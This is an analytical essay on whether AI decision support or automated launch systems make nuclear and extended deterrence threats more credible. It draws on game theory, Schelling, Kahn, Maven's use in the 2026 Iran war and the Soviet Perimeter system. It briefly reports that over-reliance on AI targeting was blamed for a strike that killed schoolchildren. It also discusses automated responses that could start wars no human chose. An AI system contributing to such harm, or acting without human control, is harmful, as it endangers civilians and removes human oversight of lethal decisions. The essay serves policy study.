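# Would AI decision support make deterrence threats more or less credible?

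## What makes a threat credible, and where does AI enter a crisis decision?

Deterrence is the use of a threat to stop a rival from doing something it has not yet done. A government names an act, such as invading a neighbour, and announces the punishment that will follow. If the threat works, the government never has to carry out the punishment, so deterrence depends on what the rival expects. Nuclear-armed states have relied on such expectations for much of their security since the early Cold War. They are now bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into the systems they use to watch for attacks, plan operations and pick targets, and it is an open question whether this makes their threats easier or harder to believe.

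Suppose a nuclear power, the guarantor, has a small ally that borders a stronger rival. The guarantor warns the rival that if its troops cross the ally's border, the guarantor will strike back, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Strategists call a threat made on behalf of another state *extended deterrence*. France took a step in this direction in March 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron disclosed plans for a larger arsenal and a policy of "forward deterrence" to strengthen the security of other European states, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

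Suppose instead that the rival has already seized a strip of the ally's land and the guarantor demands it back. This threat is a form of *compellence*, which aims to make a rival do something or undo what it has done. Compellence requires more of the rival than deterrence does, because the rival has to reverse itself publicly and can't just stay where it is and deny that it ever meant to move.

Real crises mix deterrence and compellence. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) imagine that Russia invades Estonia and then threatens NATO with nuclear attack if the alliance intervenes. The threat is meant to deter, because NATO's forces have not yet moved. It is also meant to compel, because it presses the members to back out of Article 5, the treaty clause in which they promised to defend one another. In this scenario Russia makes the threat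 and NATO has to decide whether to believe it, but the same terms apply when NATO makes the threat.

*Capability* is the means to carry out the threat, and *resolve* is the willingness to accept the harm that doing so would bring. *Credibility* is the probability the rival assigns to the guarantor acting on its threat if the rival crosses the line. That estimate can be wrong. A guarantor with thousands of warheads clearly has the capability, but the rival may still think it would never risk its own cities for an ally's capital. Schwartz and Horowitz give two reasons why nuclear threats between nuclear states tend to look like bluffs. A target with a secure second-strike force, one that would survive a first attack, can answer with a devastating blow, so carrying out the threat would be irrational. The stigma on nuclear use, to the extent that it exists, also adds political, economic and social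 penalties. One common remedy is a threat that would do the guarantor less harm to carry out. The US under secretary of war for policy, Elbridge Colby, spoke in August 2026 of "rationally employable, limited options", which Perry World House reads as a response to the risk of escalation in conventional wars between great powers.

*Effectiveness* is whether the threat changes what the rival does, and even a fully credible threat can fail to do so. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and again from February 2026, so Tehran had little reason to doubt that they would use force. Yet Perry World House notes that by November 2026 they had not coerced Iran into negotiating away its nuclear programme. Iran seems to have believed the threat but preferred being attacked to making that concession.

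### The threshold

A little arithmetic shows how credibility and effectiveness connect. Say the rival gains G from invading if the guarantor does not carry out its threat, and loses L if it does. Holding back counts as zero. If p is the rival's estimate of the probability that the guarantor will act, the expected value of invading is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

The rival holds back when this is negative, which happens when

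p > G / (G + L).

With G = 10 and L = 90, the threshold is 10/100, or 10%. If the loss rises to L = 990, the threshold falls to 10/1,000, or 1%. A nuclear threat can therefore work even though hardly anyone believes it, because the loss is so large that a slim chance of it is enough. The threshold also rises with the value the rival places on the ally's territory. If that value is 110 instead of 10, the rival must see a 10% chance (110/1,100) of even the larger loss to be deterred.

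A change in p therefore matters only if it crosses the threshold. If the threshold is 10%, a rise in the rival's estimate from 2% to 6% triples the threat's credibility, but the rival still invades. A rise from 8% to 12% is also four points, and it stops the invasion. A rise from 40% to 60% is much larger but has no effect, because the rival was already holding back. Evidence that AI makes a threat more believable is therefore not enough to show that AI strengthens deterrence.

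No guarantor knows its rival's G, L or p, and no leader calculates a product before invading. The guarantor faces a range of possible rivals with different thresholds. Raising p improves its odds of deterring an invasion by the share of those rivals whose thresholds lie between the old and new estimates. If most of them would have held back or invaded either way, the improvement is small.

The zero for holding back also assumes that a rival who complies will not be harmed, a promise that strategists call *assurance*. If the rival expects a loss C even when it holds back, because it thinks the guarantor means to attack regardless, the threshold rises to (G + C)/(G + L). With G = 10, L = 90 and C = 20, that is 30% instead of 10%. A system that makes the guarantor look readier to strike can raise both p and C, and the rise in C weakens the deterrent effect of the rise in p.

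AI could in principle change any of these quantities. Better targeting raises L by making the punishment worse, and better defence of the ally's border lowers G by making the invasion less rewarding. Neither requires the rival to revise its view of the guarantor's willingness to fight. Most of the argument about AI and credibility concerns p, and how software might affect p depends on how a government gets from an invasion to a response.

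### From warning to execution

A crisis decision has six steps. In the running example, sensors and agents report that troops are moving toward the ally's border (warning). Analysts judge whether they are seeing an exercise or an invasion (interpretation). Staff officers draw up possible responses (options), and advisers favour one of them (recommendation). The leader chooses (decision), and the armed forces carry out the order (execution).

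US nuclear doctrine divides the work in a similar way. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, lists its five functions. Situation monitoring covers warning and much of interpretation, planning produces the options, and decision-making includes review and consultation. Force direction carries out the decision, including any order to stop or to disable weapons, and force management covers training, maintenance and supply in peacetime. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, stresses that a launch order would come at the end of a long process involving many interdependent systems. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications. Leaders might have days or weeks, but only minutes if they meant to launch before incoming missiles landed.

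Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that existing US early-warning systems already detect and track possible missile launches semi-automatically and leave the interpretation to human operators. Machine learning can improve the detection. In 2024 the arms maker Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is likely to be a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. Other software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or spot odd readings that point to a faulty sensor. Spotting faulty sensors matters because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms.

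Interpretation is harder for a machine than detection. Agahi notes that software may be good at detecting a launch but may lack the political and military context needed to judge whether the launch is a genuine threat. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has nevertheless announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. According to Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, the consultancy Rhombus Power and Silicon Valley contractors working with US special forces have reportedly tested systems that try to anticipate an adversary's aggression.

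For options and recommendations, the likely tools are planning software and large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They can quickly draft many courses of action and estimate how the rival would respond to each. Daryl Kimball warns in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that commanders under pressure may receive a machine-generated list of options that leaves out more creative solutions. He also points to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. When a leader has six minutes and one highlighted option, the software heavily influences the decision, even though the leader formally makes it.

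AI can summarise information and answer questions at the decision step, but if it does more than that, it has replaced the decision-maker. At execution, it can match weapons to targets and pass on orders faster.

These steps also explain where a threat's credibility comes from. The rival's estimate p is roughly the chance that the guarantor recognises the invasion in time, multiplied by the chance that its leader then orders the strike and the chance that its forces carry it out successfully. If the rival puts these at 90%, 10% and 90%, p is 8.1%, short of the 10% threshold. Raising the first and last figures to 99% with excellent sensors and communications brings p only to 9.8%, while raising just the middle figure to 13% brings it to 10.5%. In extended deterrence the doubt is mostly about the leader's decision, so AI at the other steps will affect credibility mainly by making that decision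 more or less likely. When a country threatens to retaliate for a nuclear attack on itself, however, the rival may take its will for granted and doubt whether anyone would be alive to give the order, so sturdier warning and communications matter a great deal.

### Advice and automated response

Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could enter a decision to go to war. In the first, decision-support systems offer predictions or recommendations, and humans make the final decision. In the second, which they call automated self-defence, a government effectively lets a machine start hostilities in particular circumstances. Their examples are automated replies to cyber attacks and volatile encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles. Both could start a conflict that no human had chosen.

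Here, *AI decision support* means software that gathers, interprets or recommends while a human decides. An *automated response* is a system that, once switched on, acts when set conditions are met, with no further human decision. One way to tell them apart is to suppose that the rival has crossed the line and everyone in the guarantor's government does nothing. The strike goes ahead only if the response is automated. The distinction doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is, so a tripwire with a simple rule is an automated response, and a highly capable model that writes briefing papers is decision support. Some arrangements fall in between, such as the Soviet Perimeter system, which kept a human in the chain.

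Automated response and decision support affect p differently. An automated response removes the leader's hesitation from the product, so if the rival believes the system is on and works, the middle figure rises from 10% to nearly 100%. Decision support can only increase or reduce that hesitation. A confident recommendation to strike might embolden a leader, while a sober estimate of the retaliation might make the leader more hesitant.

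In practice the line is less clear than the test suggests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) argues that it is unclear what meaningful human control amounts to when decision-makers rely on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has shortened the available time so much that they must rely on it to keep up. This is a serious objection to any claim that a human in the loop guarantees human judgment. It weakens the distinction less from a rival's point of view, because a leader who nearly always follows the AI can still refuse, and a rival considering an invasion will wonder whether the leader will refuse this time.

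### Adoption by late 2026

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear communications or formal decision procedures. But he thought AI was almost certain to enter indirectly, through neighbouring intelligence and conventional systems, and warned that nuclear decision-makers might not know that AI had shaped the information they were seeing.

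Accounts from 2026 differ in how much they emphasize AI's role in nuclear operations. In June, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) judged that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear communications, but the department concentrated on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. Kimball wrote in September that the US, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to integrate AI into nuclear command and control as well as conventional systems. The Nuclear Threat Initiative took a middle position that month, saying that AI was already beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise through intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support.

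Much of the disagreement disappears once we identify which step each author means. Agahi, like Scharre and Depp, describes projects (missile-track software, the fusion of sensor data, network security) that serve warning and interpretation or protect the links between steps, far from the leader's choice. Governments have readily disavowed launch decisions by AI, though Perry World House points out that they have not formally committed to renouncing them. Kimball's claim about China and Russia is the hardest to check from outside.

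American commanders have openly supported using AI in military decision-making. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces, said in October 2024 that advanced AI and data analytics "improve our deterrence posture", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) reports. In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority, in testimony that Shanahan quotes. His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, told the command's Deterrence Symposium in August 2026 that the Pentagon was modernising nuclear command while integrating AI and autonomous systems, according to Salem's *STRATCOM*. Correll has also said that AI will enhance key decisions without replacing the humans who make them, and GovCIO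 Media's *Stratcom Commander* quotes him acknowledging that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in deploying new technology. Cotton expected AI to bring better and faster decisions and closer integration of conventional and nuclear forces, but a rival could accept that AI improves these capabilities and still doubt that an American president would fight for Estonia.

In conventional war, by contrast, AI decision support has become routine. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the US company Palantir that combines data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. It shares its name with Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI effort of 2017. A Pentagon official told a conference that the system's users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart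 System*). A memo in March directed that it become a programme of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

NATO, the guarantor of states like Estonia in the running example, has its own version. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the system reached full operational capability on June 22, 2026, and is cleared for classified networks and live missions. NATO (2026) describes it as a platform that connects command systems across the alliance and can run any AI model, including models from France's Mistral and America's Meta.

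Rivals could learn all this from public sources, since the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, was in part a public demonstration. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) recounts that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and that the attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By March 11, Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) was citing press reports that credited AI with part of that pace. That month, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, praised AI tools for letting leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Harper quotes the Pentagon's AI chief on 13,000 targets in 38 days.

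The same audience also saw the failures. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Agahi reports at least 123 children killed. Press reports citing US officials attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not published its own findings by late November. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region.

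For a rival judging the next threat, the war was strong evidence about L, the damage an attack would do, because it showed that an American military with Maven can do a great deal of damage very quickly. It was much weaker evidence about p, the chance that the threat would be carried out. President Trump gave the order to attack, and the public accounts place Maven in the work that followed, finding and striking targets. Erskine and Miller urge those who study military AI to shift their focus "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room", but the war in Iran showed the world AI on the battlefield. Rivals still have to guess what a government would do with AI advice while deciding whether to fight. Shanahan cautions that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into nuclear command, or contemplating less human oversight there, could be destabilising. Iran's ambassador to the United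 Nations, Gholamhossein Darzi, told the Security Council on November 24 that rapid technological advances increase the risks of "escalation, miscalculation and civilian casualties". A diplomat's speech is weak evidence of what his government privately believes, but Darzi was describing an adversary more likely to blunder, not one more certain to carry out its threats.

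## Why might giving up control make a threat more believable?

In extended deterrence, the rival mostly doubts that the guarantor's leader would order a strike, and a small game shows why. The rival first chooses whether to invade. If it does, the guarantor either strikes or backs down. As before, the rival gains 10 from an unopposed invasion and loses 90 if the guarantor strikes. Suppose the ally is worth 20 to the guarantor. A strike would save the ally, but the guarantor would lose 100 in the retaliation.

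| Outcome | Rival | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| The rival holds back | 0 | 0 |
| The rival invades, the guarantor backs down | 10 | −20 |
| The rival invades, the guarantor strikes | −90 | −100 |

Game theorists solve such a game by starting with the last move. Once the rival's troops have crossed the border, the guarantor compares −100 with −20 and backs down. The rival can predict this, so it invades and gains 10 instead of the 0 it would get for holding back.

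If the guarantor gives up the option of backing down, an invasion leads to a strike regardless of what anyone wants at the time. The rival therefore compares −90 with 0 and doesn't invade. Having fewer choices leaves the guarantor with 0 instead of −20, and the strike in which it would lose 100 never happens. This works only if the guarantor gives up the option before the rival moves and the rival knows it has done so.

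A *commitment device* is an arrangement that removes or penalises the option of backing down later. In this game, a penalty larger than 80 works as well as removing the option. A penalty of 50 would lower the value of backing down to −70, which is still better than −100.

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, thought the problem would arise even after an attack on the United States itself, not only after an attack on an ally. In a passage collected in *Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010), he argued that once a president's anger had faded, the president would see that nothing could undo the damage and that revenge might make less sense than salvaging what was left.

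*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this reasoning to automated launch systems. Governments can also make nuclear use look likelier by putting weapons on hair-trigger alert, giving junior officers launch authority or making public threats. But these methods leave the decision to a person, who can see that launching would be ruinous. A computer takes this into account only if someone has programmed it to. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore expect a leader who switches on an automated system to make a more credible threat than one who keeps the decision. Their survey experiments partly support this.

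### Certain and uncertain commitments

This tactic is usually illustrated with the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, only the other can swerve to avoid a crash. Automating its response is the closest a government can come to doing the same.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the drawback of throwing out your steering wheel is that you crash if the other driver turns out to be crazy. Waiting is no safer, since the other driver may throw out their wheel first. In the two-step game, suppose that 30% of rivals would invade even if they were certain of a strike, perhaps because they can't control their own forces. Without any commitment, every rival invades and the guarantor gets −20. With a fully automatic strike, the other 70% hold back, but the guarantor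 gets −100 in the remaining 30% of cases, for an average of −30. The commitment makes the guarantor worse off on average once more than a fifth of rivals can't be deterred.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who shaped much of Cold War strategy, proposed getting around this with threats that leave something to chance in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). If the guarantor's device has an 11% chance of striking after an invasion, an ordinary rival expects 0.89 × 10 − 0.11 × 90, or −1, from invading and still holds back. If an undeterrable rival invades, the guarantor expects 0.11 × (−100) + 0.89 × (−20), or −28.8, instead of the −100 from a certain strike. If 30% of rivals are undeterrable, the guarantor's average is about −8.6, much better than if it did nothing or committed to a certain strike.

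The device has to make the draw because a leader who promises to strike with a probability of 11% will, when the time comes, prefer not to strike at all. Schelling points out that a threatener who says only that he "may" act concedes that he may not, and so reveals that the choice is still his. Schelling therefore rejected the common advice to keep the enemy guessing if that meant guessing about a choice that remained open, since the enemy would guess that the threatener would rather not act. Uncertainty helps the threatener only when the outcome depends on events that neither side fully controls.

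Schelling's ideal instrument was a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and if a certain number comes up, the box sets off a total war. The Russians know the odds, and the owner can't stop the box until they comply. Schelling meant it mainly for compellence. A country trying to deter an advance may only need to burn the bridges behind it and wait, but one trying to force a retreat usually has to start the punishment and continue until the other side moves. Nobody would start a punishment that was certain to be catastrophic. A 1% weekly risk of catastrophe is easier to start, and because it adds up to about 10% over ten weeks and 41% over a year, both sides have reason to settle quickly. In a footnote, Schelling added that a more automatic mechanism may make the tactic less risky, because the enemy has less to gain by prolonging the crisis to see whether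 the threatener will lose its nerve.

He did not expect anyone to build the box, but he thought real crises already worked in a similar way, through false alarms, panic, misread orders and troops in the wrong place. He defined *brinkmanship* as deliberately creating a risk of war that one does not completely control. He compared the brink to a slope that grows steeper, where a person may slip despite every effort to stay up, rather than a cliff edge from which one decides whether to jump. He believed that sending American troops to Lebanon in 1958 succeeded because it was risky. President Kennedy later put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in war at "between one out of three and even", far above the 10% that would deter the rival in the example.

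An automated response that always worked would be like the discarded steering wheel. A real system would be closer to the roulette box, because its sensors sometimes fail and its software sometimes misclassifies, but nobody would know the odds. It might also go off when the rival had done nothing. The rival runs that risk even if it complies, so the risk gives it no reason to comply and counts instead as the loss C, which raises the threshold for deterrence.

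Kahn imagined an extreme version of the automatic strike in a 1960 passage, reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014). A $10 billion device, capable of destroying all human life, would sit thousands of feet underground, connected by computer to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If five nuclear bombs exploded over the country, the machine would destroy the Earth. For lesser provocations, including attacks on allies, he imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine". The United States would publish a criminal code for the Soviet Union, give the computer all the information it needed about world affairs, and have it blow up the world at the first violation.

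Kahn meant the doomsday machine as a criticism. Wohlstetter lists the six qualities Kahn wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine is about as frightening and inexorable as anything could be, and Kahn accepted that it "maximizes the probability that deterrence will work". He rejected it because it wasn't controllable. Some deterrent threats eventually fail, and if this one did, it would kill everybody before anyone could intervene. Schelling's smaller, random threats partly address this problem by making punishment less certain so that a failure is less destructive on average.

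### Tied hands and sunk costs

The example so far assumes that the rival knows exactly how much the guarantor values the ally. In a real crisis, the rival has to guess. If the ally were worth 120 to the guarantor instead of 20, the guarantor would lose 120 by backing down and 100 by striking, so its threat would be sincere. It would want to convince the rival that it values the ally at 120, but so would a guarantor that values the ally at only 20.

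In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguishes two ways leaders can prove they mean a threat: tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties hands by creating *audience costs*, the political damage they would suffer only if they made a threat and then backed down. A leader sinks costs by spending money in advance that can't be recovered whatever happens next, for example by mobilising troops.

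In the game, an audience cost above 80 changes the guarantor's last move because it makes backing down worse than striking. A sunk cost lowers the value of both options equally, so it doesn't change that choice and can only serve as evidence of the guarantor's resolve. A guarantor that values the ally at 20 would spend at most 20 to prevent the invasion, so a rival that sees it spend 25 can conclude that the guarantor is the more determined kind. Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands with audience costs than by sinking costs, although tying their hands carries a greater risk of war. In his model, leaders never bluff with either signal.

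Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objects that military mobilisation, the most familiar signal, both costs the government money whether or not it fights and makes fighting more attractive later by improving its odds of winning. When Slantchev includes both effects in one model, bluffing becomes possible again.

An automated response is an extreme way of tying hands because it removes the option of backing down. The money spent on building it is a minor signal by comparison. AI decision support is a poor signal of either kind. Even a government with no intention of fighting for Estonia would buy an expensive platform like Maven, because it is useful in many conventional operations. By Slantchev's reasoning, however, if AI raises the chance of winning, it makes fighting less unattractive and so makes a threat to fight a little more believable. This could matter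 in a conventional war, but against a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons, the improvement would have to cut the guarantor's expected loss from 100 to below 20.

### A rule for signalling

A machine that strikes whenever troops cross a line will do so whether or not the guarantor cares about what lies behind that line. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) proposes binding how a government signals its resolve instead of how it responds to an attack. Before the government knows how much a future dispute will matter to it, it commits to a rule that fixes which costly action it will take once it does know. The rule compels the government to reveal its actual resolve but leaves it free to fight or back down if an attack comes.

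The paper models a defender that holds something a challenger wants. The defender may be resolved or unresolved, and the challenger can't tell which. The defender takes a visible action, possibly at some loss to itself, then the challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender decides whether to fight. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the object is worth 3 to a resolved defender and 0.8 to an unresolved one. The defender wins a war 60% of the time and loses 1.5 from fighting whether or not it wins. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 to the resolved defender and 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02 to the unresolved one. Conceding is worth 0, so only the resolved defender fights. If the defender were certain to fight, two-thirds of possible challengers would stay away and the rest would attack anyway.

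Without a rule, the resolved defender has to spend enough to discourage imitation. An unresolved defender would spend up to two-thirds of 0.8, or about 0.53, to be mistaken for a resolved one, so the resolved defender has to spend that much. With a rule, imitation is impossible and any visible difference in behaviour is enough, so the resolved defender can spend the smallest available amount, 0.1 in the example.

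The rule can make spending a sign that a government does not intend to fight. If the defender is resolved 80% of the time, requiring the resolved defender to spend 0.1 costs 0.08 on average, while requiring the unresolved defender to spend it costs only 0.02. So when resolve is likely, the best rule makes the unresolved defender spend, and a challenger learns to treat inaction as a sign of resolve.

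No government would follow such a rule voluntarily, because if it discovered that it was unresolved, it would have to spend resources revealing this to its rival. Someone or something else must carry out the rule, so Sawada and colleagues turn to laws and automated algorithms. A legislature could require agencies to take set measures under set conditions. The American DEFCON system already ties threat levels to prearranged states of military readiness. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the alert was both visible and expensive. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told colleagues that the Russians would immediately notice any reduction in it and that it was using up large amounts of spare parts. An algorithm could also carry out the rule by assessing resolve, choosing the action and executing it. It might issue warnings that trigger costly measures, or fire ammunition where it would hurt nobody.

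The same example allows a comparison with a machine that always fights. Suppose the defender is as likely to be resolved as not. The model's formulas then give these results:

| Arrangement | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Costly signals without a rule | 0.78 | 1 in 6 |
| Costly signals under a rule fixed in advance | 1.00 | 1 in 6 |
| A commitment that makes every defender fight | 1.15 | 1 in 3 |

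Tying every defender's hands gives the highest payoff, and Sawada and colleagues prove that large enough audience costs always give a higher payoff than their own proposal. But the chance of war doubles, because the third of challengers that can't be deterred now face a defender that has to fight even when it would have preferred to concede. The ranking also depends on war doing fairly little damage. In the two-step game, where fighting brings nuclear retaliation, a guarantor that valued its ally at 20 would refuse to tie its hands if more than a fifth of rivals were undeterrable.

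Sawada and colleagues add that governments can rarely create audience costs of the required size. When the costs are smaller, unresolved defenders bluff, and some challengers who try to call a bluff face a defender that was serious. The signalling rule then gives the defender a higher payoff and a lower chance of war. Its practical weakness is that the algorithm has to assess resolve. How much Estonia matters to Washington is a political judgment, and the officials who supply the inputs would have a strong incentive to exaggerate Estonia's importance.

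### How firmly can a machine bind?

All these arguments assume that the commitment holds, but people design an automated system and switch it on, and they may be able to switch it off. If the guarantor can cancel the strike after the invasion, the game has a third step, at which the leader again compares −100 with −20 and cancels. A rival that expects this will invade, just as it would without the machine.

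An imperfect override does less damage to the threat's credibility. Suppose the guarantor stops the machine in time in 85% of cases. The chance of a strike is then 15%, which is above the rival's threshold of 10%, so the threat still deters. The override would have to work at least 90% of the time to make invasion worthwhile. A machine that its owners can probably, but not certainly, stop is another of Schelling's threats that leave something to chance. Sawada and colleagues leave to future research the case of algorithms that a government can interfere with.

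However, most governments worry about accidents, so they will want the best override they can get. Kahn wrote that most decision-makers would choose near-surrender or a large risk of surprise attack over a doomsday machine. He had once been wary of discussing the idea in case a colonel tried to order one, and was surprised that everybody rejected it. Schwartz and Horowitz also expect leaders to be reluctant to give up personal control. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, see a strong organisational bias toward keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

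Horowitz and colleagues think a state that fears losing its ability to retaliate may accept the risk of accidents from automation because the alternative looks worse. A regime that fears a coup may also like a system that a few trusted people can run. They think other states might automate their launch procedures, or threaten to, for coercive advantage. The United States has secure retaliatory forces and so has little reason to take this risk. Yet it also makes the most demanding promises to allies, so the state that most needs a commitment device for extended deterrence is among the least likely to build one. Its allies might not want one either. Kahn warned that allies would find a threat of general war over minor provocations too dangerous to live with if it was credible, and unreliable if it was not.

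Programmers can also build in caution, for example by requiring confirmation from several kinds of sensor or setting a minimum number of troops that triggers a response. Each safeguard lowers the risk of an accidental launch but also gives the rival something to exploit. If the system responds only to a force of 5,000, the rival can send 4,000, and then another 4,000 a month later. Schelling noted that aggressors who act "in moderate bites" are especially hard to threaten.

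More capable software could make a threat less believable. A tripwire makes a threat believable because it triggers whatever the consequences. If engineers instead give a system the government's own aims and let it judge each situation, it will back down for the same reasons the leader would. Its behavior would also be harder for an adversary to predict. In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä discusses bargaining between advanced AI systems, not between states, but the paper's definition of the ability to commit applies here too, since it requires that others can form a correct picture of what you will do. Leskelä argues that AI systems built by current methods may be as opaque to one another as human brains are, and might therefore be poor at making commitments even if they are very capable in other ways. By this reasoning, a crude system that follows a short, published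 rule would make a threat more believable than a sophisticated model would.

A rival can give up control too. Kahn predicted that the Soviets would answer a doomsday machine by rushing to build their own, and that each side would race to publish its criminal code first. He joked that the codes would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would forbid the other side to have a doomsday machine. If two drivers heading toward each other throw out their steering wheels at the same moment, both have made perfectly credible threats, and they crash. The advantage goes to whoever commits first and makes sure the other side notices, which encourages haste.

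An automated threat helps whichever side has already put itself in the other's way, and that side may well be the aggressor rather than the defender. In Schwartz and Horowitz's Estonian scenario, Russian troops are already in the country when Moscow announces that its computers will launch if NATO sends missiles or strike aircraft. NATO then has to choose between backing down and triggering the launch. Schelling made the same point with cars. If I park across your road, you decide whether we collide.

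AI decision support does not bind either side in this way. Suppose the guarantor's software recommends a strike after the invasion. The leader can compare −100 with −20 and decline, so a rival that already expected the leader to back down has no reason to change its mind. Advice could persuade a leader that retaliation would be milder than feared, but the leader would still have a choice. Advice would work as a commitment only if ignoring it carried a penalty, which in this example would have to exceed 80. A leaked recommendation might embarrass a president who had rejected it, but the embarrassment would hardly be enough to make nuclear retaliation the better option. A legislature could require the armed forces to raise their alert whenever the software's warning passed a set level. That would commit the government to a signal, as Sawada and colleagues propose, but the leader could still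 decide not to strike.

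## How can a rival know that a machine is really in charge?

A government that hands a launch decision to a computer gives its rival little to see, because the change is in software, whose effects are hard to demonstrate before a crisis. In a game of chicken, a driver can show that they can't swerve by throwing the steering wheel out of the window. Horowitz and colleagues say that a state that has automated its response but can't show it is like a driver who tears out the wheel but can't throw it from the car. The other driver, still expecting a swerve, drives straight on.

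In the two-step game, this is the worst result for the guarantor. The rival invades because it assumes a hesitant leader is still in charge. The hidden machine then strikes, and the guarantor gets −100 instead of the −20 it would have got by backing down.

Missiles and warheads are easier to show than launch software. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) note in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that nuclear states have traditionally been free to display their arsenals because rivals have no effective countermeasure to a nuclear attack. A parade of missiles shows a rival how much damage to expect but not how to prevent it. If the rival could read a launch system's code, it might learn which sensors to blind or how to break in, so Schwartz and Horowitz think states are very unlikely to share that code. The political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Green study this kind of dilemma, which the Saltzman Institute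 of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* describes as how to exploit a secret capability politically without letting an enemy neutralise it.

Even if the owner let a rival read the code, the rival could not be sure that the same code would be running a week later. Theorists have studied an idealised version of such an inspection, called program equilibrium, in which each player is a computer program that can read the other's source code before it acts. Leskelä points out that a player could cheat simply by changing something else in the surroundings before the inspection. The owner of a launch system, for example, might wire a cut-off switch between the computer and the missiles. Leskelä also considers a trusted third party that checks commitments for both sides, but nuclear states are unlikely to let outsiders into their command bunkers.

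### The Soviet Perimeter system

The Soviet Union built a nearly automatic system for nuclear retaliation and kept it secret. Its engineers devised the system, called Perimeter or Dead Hand, in the 1970s because they feared that a sudden American strike would kill everyone with the authority to order retaliation. In *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the nuclear-weapons analyst Blair (1993) explained how it worked, drawing on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it and with US officials who corroborated key details.

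The system was normally off. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, would switch it on by sending a "fail deadly" message to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the unlock codes that normally prevented lower ranks from launching missiles, so the station could then act without the General Staff. A network of sensors monitored Soviet territory for the light, radiation, ground shock and air pressure of nuclear explosions. If the sensors detected an attack, the system checked whether it could still reach the General Staff. According to a reconstruction by Horowitz and colleagues, it then waited for a set period, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour. If no order to halt came, launch authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker.

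The officers would then launch command rockets carrying radio transmitters. During a flight of about 30 minutes, the rockets would cross the Soviet missile fields and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, which would fire without any action by their local crews.

This version of Perimeter, then, would not have struck if everyone had done nothing. It bypassed the Soviet leaders and most of the chain of command but left a few officers who could refuse. Stanislav Petrov had shown in 1983 that refusal was possible. He was on watch when a Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence. He put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 and reported a malfunction. But Petrov still had superiors to report to. The officers in the bunker would have heard nothing from Moscow while their sensors registered nuclear explosions, which would have given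 them much more reason to launch.

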